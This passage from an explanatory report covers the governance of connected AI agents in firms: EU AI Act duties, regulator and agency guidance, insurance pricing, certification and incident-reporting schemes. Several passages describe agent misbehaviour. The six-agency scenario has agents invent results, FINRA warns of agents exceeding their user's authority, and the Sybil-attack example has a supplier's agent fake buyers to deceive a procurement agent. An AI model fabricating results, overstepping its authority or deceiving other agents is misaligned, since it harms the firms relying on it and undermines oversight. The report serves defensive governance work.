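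Liability also deters poorly when each victim loses little. Suppose a chatbot's wrong advice costs 1,000 customers $650 each in a year, and 2 per cent of them claim. The firm pays $13,000 for $650,000 of harm. A $50,000-a-year check that prevented all the errors would save the firm money only if at least 7.7 per cent of the customers claimed.

### EU duties for organisations that use high-risk AI

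The European Union's AI Act sets duties that apply before any victim makes a claim. They cover organisations that use high-risk systems, such as AI for recruitment, credit assessment or critical infrastructure. The manufacturer's four supply-chain agents would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants would.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed these duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products such as machinery, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The delay covers organisations that use these systems as well as their suppliers, since EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional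 provisions* lists the section containing deployers' duties among those with new dates.

Most of the duties are in one article of the Act, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* summarises. The deploying organisation must:

- follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs;
- manage the input data and keep the system's logs for at least six months;
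- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and inform people about whom it helps to make decisions;
- report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities, as the text quoted by Blue Note Logic specifies.

The organisation must also suspend the system if its use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. Standard Intelligence puts the maximum fine for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

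None of this requires a failure record, but the duties apply to one system at a time. The Act requires providers to make high-risk systems resilient to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, but it doesn't require a deploying organisation to test a combination of agents. Suppose the ranking agent sends its shortlist to an ordinary scheduling agent, which drops every applicant whose phone number has a foreign format. The firm could supervise the ranking carefully and still exclude those applicants, so it would do better to supervise the whole path from application to interview.

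The reporting duty also does not cover many failures between agents. A serious incident under the Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Spending $3.8 million on unneeded materials would not normally qualify, and neither would a near miss. Six months of logs may also not be enough, because some errors are found only at the annual stock count.

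### What financial regulators expect

Financial firms already answer to supervisors for their systems and records, so regulators can often deal with agents under existing rules. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed their user's authority or make decisions in so many steps that they are hard to audit. The report created no new duties, but firms can use it to anticipate what FINRA is likely to ask about.

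The Monetary Authority of Singapore went further in November 2025, when it proposed AI risk guidelines that would apply to all financial institutions and cover agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI and assess how much each use matters. An inventory that lists agents one by one could omit links like those between the HR, IT and finance agents, unless it records what each agent reads and can change.

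Under EU rules, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, financial institutions keep the logs of high-risk systems with the records that financial law already requires, which avoids some duplication.

### Guidance for connected agents

Singapore launched its governance framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

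The current version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the authority IMDA dated 20 May 2026, adds a part on risks between agents. One of these risks is agent sprawl, in which a firm acquires more agents than anyone keeps track of. To address this, IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one central system. It also recommends structuring messages between agents, limiting shared memory, and testing agents individually and together. Since a change to one agent can affect others, firms should define which changes trigger a review.

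IMDA's case studies show how companies apply such advice. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm an error could do, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now resolves the safest 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate.

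Another company in the framework, Stability Solutions, runs 26 agents across almost all its functions. They have wide access to internal information so that they can coordinate, for example by warning engineers about a marketing campaign that clashes with an upgrade. When the company built an agent for outsiders, it restricted that agent's data and had staff vet incoming messages. These measures protect against hostile outsiders, but they would not stop a mistake from spreading among the 26 agents.

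The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is stricter. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider first whether they could drop a low-value process altogether. The manufacturer's procurement agent, which can commit $50,000 a day, would probably not qualify. Singapore's framework would allow the agent to run within set limits, with human approval for large or irreversible orders.

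The six agencies concentrate on security, but they also describe failures that involve no attacker. In one scenario, a small fault makes agents repeatedly re-plan and hand unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, and others accept them. The agencies recommend strict controls on handoffs, one audit log for all exchanges between agents, and tests with and without other agents present. They also recommend STPA and a companion method, CAST, which examines the whole system when investigating incidents.

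They suggest letting several agents approve moderately important actions and adding a person only when the stakes are high. This gives little protection if the approving agents tend to miss the same problems.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and impact, internal audits and continual improvement. An independent auditor can certify compliance, but the certificate covers the management process, not how well any particular agent works. The standard has no controls specific to interactions between agents, although a firm can include them in its risk assessment.

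In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general AI risk framework, which is also voluntary. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, with separate versions for single agents and multi-agent systems. Such controls can limit what a compromised agent reaches, but they may not reveal that two agents have incompatible targets.

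| Document | Type | Provisions on multi-agent systems | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Central registry, structured messages, joint tests | Sets no standard that a joint test must meet |
| Six-agency guidance | Voluntary guidance | Controls on handoffs, shared audit log, tests with other agents present | Concentrates on security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard with certification | None specific to them | Certifies management, not performance |
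| NIST's work | Voluntary framework and proposed controls | A separate set of security controls, proposed in 2025 | Does not settle conflicts between objectives |

### What insurers can and cannot price

Besides following guidance to reduce losses, a firm can use insurance to help bear them. It may already have some cover without knowing it, because an older liability policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay when an agent harms a customer. Insurers call this silent cover, and some want to end it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

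Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A buyer should check whether such a policy covers errors that spread from another agent, and whose losses it covers. A liability policy pays for claims by other people, not for the manufacturer's own unneeded materials.

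To set a premium, an insurer estimates the expected loss and adds its costs, a margin for uncertainty and a profit. Suppose it has observed 200 similar firms for a year each and seen no $15 million forecasting failure. The 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly probability of such a failure is about 1.5 per cent, so the expected yearly loss per firm could be between almost nothing and $225,000. If every firm had a reliable cap that limited the loss to $100,000, the top of that range would fall to $1,500, which would make the firms easier to insure but also reduce their need for insurance.

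A shared model creates a second problem that more data would not solve. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a faulty update to a model they all use. The expected payment is still $10 million, but one year in 200 the insurer owes $1 billion. It can limit its total payment for any one model or insure firms that use different models, but those models may still share some faults.

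Insurance can also make a firm less careful. In the earlier example, a planner's daily check cost $50,000 a year and reduced the firm's expected loss by $225,000. If a policy covered the whole loss and the premium didn't depend on the check, the firm would save $50,000 a year by dropping the check. If the insurer instead took $225,000 off the premium of firms that did the check, keeping the check would be worth $175,000 a year. The insurer therefore has to verify that the check takes place. It can also give the firm a reason to be careful by leaving it to bear part of each loss.

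### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance with a standard for agents, AIUC-1. According to AIUC, the standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, obey malicious instructions or misuse its tools, and they repeat the tests at least every quarter. An insurer can use the results in place of some of the missing loss history, because tests can reveal a weakness before anyone makes a claim.

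AIUC, which has a commercial interest in the standard's success, presents the certificate as a reason to trust an agent. Passing the tests does not show that certified agents cause fewer losses at work. Independent researchers could check whether they do by comparing insurance claims for certified and uncertified agents that do similar jobs. They would have to allow for the possibility that careful vendors are more likely to seek certificates.

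The certificate also covers only one product, so four certified agents could still fail together. The manufacturer could ask an auditor to introduce a tenfold forecast error into the connected system, and ask its insurer to lower the premium if the system doesn't send the resulting order.

### Learning from other firms' failures

Insurers, auditors and managers all need more failure data than one firm can produce. If a firm with ten agents has a serious failure once in five years, fifty such firms would together have about ten a year.

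Public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, contain few near misses because they rely largely on news and other public reports. In US aviation, by contrast, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, including reports of events that caused no harm.

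NASA runs the system, so reports do not go straight to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it publishes a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which still go to the authorities. Even this system can't measure how often problems occur, because reporting is voluntary.

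A firm has several reasons not to report an agent's failure. The report could become evidence in a lawsuit, worry customers, show attackers a weakness or breach a confidentiality clause in a vendor's contract. If a report costs the firm $100,000 and saves 50 other firms $10,000 each, the reporting firm loses money even though the report saves $400,000 overall.

Confidentiality might cut that cost to $5,000, but the firm would still have no financial reason to report. If only firms that contribute could read the others' reports, and access was worth $10,000 a year, reporting would pay. Some members would then submit trivial failures to keep their access, so the organiser would have to set a minimum standard for reports. The law could also prevent courts from using a report against the firm that made it, while letting victims prove their case with other evidence.

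Individuals can file aviation incident reports without their employer's approval. An office worker who reports an agent's failure may reveal trade secrets or lose their job, so a similar scheme for agents would need to protect both employees and firms. Removing names may not conceal a firm's identity if few others use a similar arrangement of agents.

The six agencies encourage organisations to share test findings and information about threats, but guidance can't give those organisations legal protection. A duty to report serious harm is more dependable than encouragement. As in aviation, a mandatory scheme for serious incidents can exist alongside a confidential one for near misses, if different bodies run them. Both schemes' forms should include a question about how the error passed between agents.

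### Should governments make binding rules now?

The case for waiting is that early rules may require the wrong precautions. For example, a law requiring a dissenting agent in every group would have increased conformity in some models. Detailed rules are also hardest for small firms to follow, because they have fewer staff to interpret them.

Guidance is easier to correct than law. IMDA revised its framework within four months, using feedback from more than 60 companies, and added risks that arise between agents. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 and first amended it two years later. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes that amendment as an attempt to ease the regulatory burden and deal with acknowledged problems in applying the Act. Singapore chose guidance partly to leave room for innovation, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore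 launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither a single organisation, however careful, nor a voluntary coalition can close, though they do not recommend policy. One example is a Sybil attack, in which one agent poses as many. Suppose a supplier's agent creates 20 false buyers that all praise its reliability. The manufacturer's procurement agent sees a good reputation, and nothing in the manufacturer's own records contradicts it. Reid and colleagues suggest linking every agent's identity to the person or organisation behind it, which works only if the whole market uses the same system.

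Such shared arrangements have been compared to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. Firms could set up similar arrangements for agents by contract. But a voluntary scheme cannot compel a dishonest supplier to join, and sellers whose agents keep prices high have no reason to invite monitoring.

These arguments mostly concern different rules, so they conflict less than they seem to. A government can require firms to identify who operates an agent, keep its logs and report serious harm without prescribing how many agents they use or how those agents communicate. Such rules would remain useful as models change and would produce some of the evidence needed to write more detailed rules. They also carry risks, since a central register of agents would attract attackers and could reveal which firms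 trade with each other. A government could start with agents that make contracts or payments on behalf of an organisation, because a false identity does the most damage there.
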